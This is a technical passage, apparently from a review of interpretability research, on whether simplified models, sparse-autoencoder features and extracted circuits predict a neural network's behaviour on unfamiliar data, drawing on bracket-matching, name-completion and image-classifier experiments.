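The Circuit Alignment Score compares circuits without explaining what they compute. To explain a network, researchers usually reduce it to the parts that seem to matter and interpret those. They can check whether the simplified network gives the same answers as the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found simplified networks that passed this check on familiar inputs but behaved differently from the original on unfamiliar ones.

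### Strings with deeper nesting

Friedman and colleagues trained small Transformers, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. These models predicted the next symbol from the string so far, whereas Li and colleagues' networks judged complete strings. Friedman and colleagues scored the models' predictions of closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

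The network's first layer works out the depth at each position, which is the number of brackets still open. The second layer then finds the bracket to close. Its attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position i and another list, called a key, for every earlier position j. Attention goes mostly to the positions where the score

s(i, j) = q_i · k_j

is highest. The right target is the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. In `([{}`, the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 2, so the head should attend to `[` and the network should write `]`.

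Each key and query contains 32 numbers. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation. They then simplified the network by keeping only the top few directions. With four directions, the simplified network almost always gave the same answer as the original on short strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often gave a different answer.

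One of the strongest directions encodes whether a depth is odd or even, and weaker ones help distinguish depths such as 1 and 3. Suppose, using made-up scores, that an opening bracket gets 5 points if its depth and the current depth are both odd or both even, and 1 more if the two depths are equal. In `([{}`, the current depth is 2 and only `[` has an even depth, so the head finds it without the extra point. In `([{<>`, the current depth is 3, and both `(` and `{` have odd depths. They score 5 and 6, but if the simplification discards the extra point they tie, and the network may close the wrong bracket. The real errors followed this pattern, with the simplified network tending to attend to a bracket an even number of positions too early.

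So many patterns are possible that almost every fresh string from the training source has a new one, so strings with new patterns are not really OOD data. Friedman and colleagues report nearly the same results on these fresh strings as on long strings with new patterns. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have revealed the flaw in this simplification.

Strings with deeper nesting than in training are a real shift from the training data. The original network got about 75% of their closing brackets right. A simplified version with eight directions did worse, particularly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded, so a researcher relying on it would have underestimated the network. Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, matched the original on every other test but did slightly better on deep strings, so it would have led to an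 overestimate. On deep strings, the original spreads more attention over other brackets, which can make its answer wrong even when the highest-scoring position is the right one.

The effect was milder in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but there was no clear difference between Java functions with familiar and deeper nesting. The effect was especially large for one head, which helps to copy words from earlier in a function. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 directions, the model's predictions for repeated words stayed the same 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in a new language.

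Friedman and colleagues suggest that also fitting the simplification to out-of-distribution data might reduce the gap. That would help explain a failure after it happens, but a developer trying to predict one does not have those data yet.

### Features that depend on the text used to find them

An SAE is also a simplification fitted to a sample of activations, so the features it finds depend on the text in that sample. Kissane and colleagues (2024) studied the direction in a chat model's activations that is associated with refusing harmful requests. SAEs trained on the model's activations from chat data could represent this direction with a few interpretable features, while SAEs trained on its activations from web text did much worse. A researcher with only the web-text SAEs could have concluded that the model had no clear refusal feature.

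If SAE features corresponded to the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of them might generalise better under distribution shift than a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two under several difficult conditions, including distribution shift, and found no consistent advantage for SAE features. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests and found that ordinary probes generalised better to unfamiliar data than SAE probes. Training the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

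These results count against using SAEs for run-time predictions. They are less relevant to inspect-and-test predictions, where researchers only use an SAE to find possible weaknesses to test. The dependence on training data matters for both uses, because an SAE cannot reveal a weakness it has no feature for. Muhamed and colleagues partly solved this problem for the profession classifier by training SAEs on text that resembled the biographies, but they knew which text to look for.

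### Circuits that leave out the model's errors

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits make the same mistakes as the model they are supposed to explain. The main task is to complete sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", where the right answer is Sara. The language model GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts.

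The researchers compared a well-known circuit that others had worked out by hand with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG estimates the importance of every connection from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three are designed to match the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

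The researchers ran each circuit alone, with everything outside it set to an average, and counted how often it chose the same name as the full model. Models tend to make errors when two answers have similar scores, and a small disturbance can change such a choice, so they also compared the errors with correct answers where the top two scores were equally close. The table shows agreement with the full model.

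| Circuit | Size | Right answers | Equally close right answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 91.1% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 81.9% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 93.0% | 11.4% |

Close choices account for only part of the difference. There are only two possible names, so when the model is wrong and a circuit disagrees with it, the circuit is right. The circuit found by hand is right on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. This is hard to see in average scores because errors are rare, and over all 100,000 prompts the circuit would agree with the model almost 99% of the time.

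A circuit like this would be a poor guide to failures on new data. Suppose a shift lowers the model's accuracy to 70%, and the circuit's rates of agreement with the model stay the same. The circuit would be right on nearly all the inputs the model gets right and on about 85% of those it gets wrong, so someone who ran it in place of the model would predict an accuracy of 95%. This example is hypothetical, because Zhang and colleagues drew their test prompts from the same source as the prompts they used to find the circuits.

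This problem does not affect de Varda and colleagues' loading measure, which does not need the circuit to reproduce the model's errors.

The results on other tasks were mixed. On a task about documenting Python functions, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Google's Gemma-2-2B reproduced 80.3% of right answers and 54.4% of errors. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find that circuit, so their rarity cannot explain the difference. A circuit with 2% of the connections in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, reproduced 80.0% of right answers, but 46.7% when the researchers considered only close choices. That was lower than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced.

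Zhang and colleagues also looked for the parts of GPT-2 that the hand-found circuit had left out. They searched for attention heads, each at a particular position in the sentence, that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors without changing many right answers. On 26,000 new prompts, adding 63 of these raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%.

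The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original one. In 107 of these, the answer became correct when the researchers replaced the information the added heads read from the object in the sentence, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". The object is irrelevant to who receives it, so it acts as a distraction that the original circuit leaves out. This suggests a stress test that varies the objects and counts the errors. However, the search used several hundred errors the researchers had already identified, and a developer with such a list could also look for a pattern in the objects directly.

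### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers often use a faithfulness score to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such scores choose the circuit that better reproduces the model's answers. Their main score uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_k log(p_k / c_k),

where p_k is the model's probability for answer k and c_k is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical, and a circuit with a lower average divergence counts as more faithful.

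Suppose the model gives Sara a probability of 0.55 and Courtney 0.45. Circuit A gives them 0.48 and 0.52, and circuit B gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The divergence from the model is 0.01 for A and 0.41 for B, so A scores better, although only B matches the model in giving Sara the higher probability. A is better on this prompt if the researcher cares about the probabilities, but B is better for predicting errors, which depend on the model's answer.

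Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better score agreed less often with the model on new prompts. For a task about comparing years, they used the share of correct completions instead of agreement. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among circuits that automated methods found for four tasks in pretrained language models. Edge-SP, like Edge Pruning, learns which connections to keep. The columns differ in what the researchers substituted for signals from outside the circuit when calculating the score.

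| Method | Signals from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the score misranked at most about a quarter of the pairs. In those pairs, the circuit it ranked higher reproduced the model's behaviour less well than the other, by an average of only one or two percentage points. The researchers tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so one point on the names task is three answers out of 300. Some of the misrankings may therefore be due to chance.

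Replacing the outside signals with zeros led to larger mistakes. In one small artificial model, the researchers knew the true circuit and altered it to create rivals of the same size. With zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 72% of comparisons between the true circuit and its rivals. In those cases, choosing the circuit with the better score lowered agreement with the model by an average of 61 percentage points.

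Geng and colleagues attribute many misrankings to the replacement signals, which put the circuit in conditions it would not meet inside the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's own signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, both on the prompts used to choose which signals to restore and on new ones. However, they could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, and the restored signals may provide information that the circuit could not have computed alone. The experiment supports their explanation but does not provide a better faithfulness score.

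### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

*Certified Circuits* offers a remedy for circuits that depend too much on the examples used to find them. Its method can be added to any existing way of finding circuits:

1. Start with a set of examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles.
2. Make 1,000 reduced versions of the set, removing each example with probability p (0.6 in the main image experiments).
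3. Find a circuit from each reduced set.
4. Keep only the components that appear in more than a share τ of the circuits (95% in the main image experiments).

With high statistical confidence, the decision to keep a component would stay the same after adding, removing or replacing up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one photograph. Other settings cover more changes but may need larger sets of examples.

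The researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, an image classifier, and tested them on other image collections. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly.

| Test pictures | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (shifted conditions) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
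| ImageNet-A (chosen to be difficult) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

*Certified Circuits* presents these figures as evidence that stable circuits capture the concept and generalise better. But each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%, so a high score does not show that the circuit can distinguish crocodiles from other animals. The figures also come from the circuit size that worked best on each collection, and choosing that size requires labelled OOD data.

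The certified circuits predict the full network's behaviour poorly on ImageNet-A. The network recognises 7% of the pictures and the circuits recognise 94%, so the circuits do not reproduce most of its failures. They may still help with repair, because their accuracy suggests that the network contains useful evidence about the class that other components override.

Stability also protects against only some spurious features. If a few crocodile photographs contain a bird, many reduced sets will include fewer of those photographs, and a component that detects birds may drop out of the circuit. But a component that detects water can pass the test if every crocodile is in water, because the same will be true in every reduced set.

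### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argued from their copying experiment that a change in a circuit need not mean that the model works differently. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, running three separate searches for each model and type of token. Even repeated searches with the same type of token produced different circuits that did the same job. They suggest that a model often has several interchangeable routes for the same information, and that small differences between examples determine which routes the search keeps.

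A test that missed every real difference would give the same result. The researchers therefore trained small models to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these models, they confirmed by ablation that the two tasks used different components, and their method detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits. This makes it more likely that rare and common tokens share a mechanism, although the method could not have detected differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

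What researchers conclude about a circuit also depends on which connections they keep when they run it. Some keep only the connections that the search selected, while others keep every outgoing connection of each component that sends information within the circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it restored many connections that the circuit was supposed to work without. It also hid the differences between circuits.

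Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running several searches and keeping the connections that most of them select. This is close to the method in *Certified Circuits* but lacks its guarantee. A developer who finds that a model uses a different circuit on new data can't conclude from this alone that the model will fail there, although low overlap between the circuits was associated with failure in de Varda and colleagues' experiment.

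### What evidence a general claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They use a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl between three kinds of question, illustrated here with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: do certain activations occur when the model refuses? A probe can answer this, but it does not show that the activations cause the refusal.
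- Intervention: does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Ablation or patching can answer this for the prompts tested, but it does not show that the same change will work on new ways of tricking the model.
- Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, would a particular change have made it refuse? An answer applies only to that prompt unless the researcher has a model of how the refusal comes about.

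Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to features and circuits. Training an SAE shows that its features can reconstruct the activations in the training sample with few active at a time, but not that other sets of features couldn't do the same. A good description of a feature lets us predict when it will be active on new text, but not what it causes. Ablating a circuit shows its effect on the tested prompts under the chosen kind of ablation, but other circuits might have the same effect.

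If two properties always occur together in the data, as with Lee and colleagues' doctor neuron, more data of the same kind will not show which property is the right explanation. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish and under what conditions they expect a finding to hold elsewhere.

This advice would prevent some of the mistakes described above. Friedman and colleagues' experiment, for example, supports only the claim that four directions are enough for short strings with familiar patterns. But Li and colleagues' results for bracket networks showed that evidence of causes is not always necessary for a good prediction, and Campos and colleagues' results for gpt-oss showed that such evidence is not always enough.
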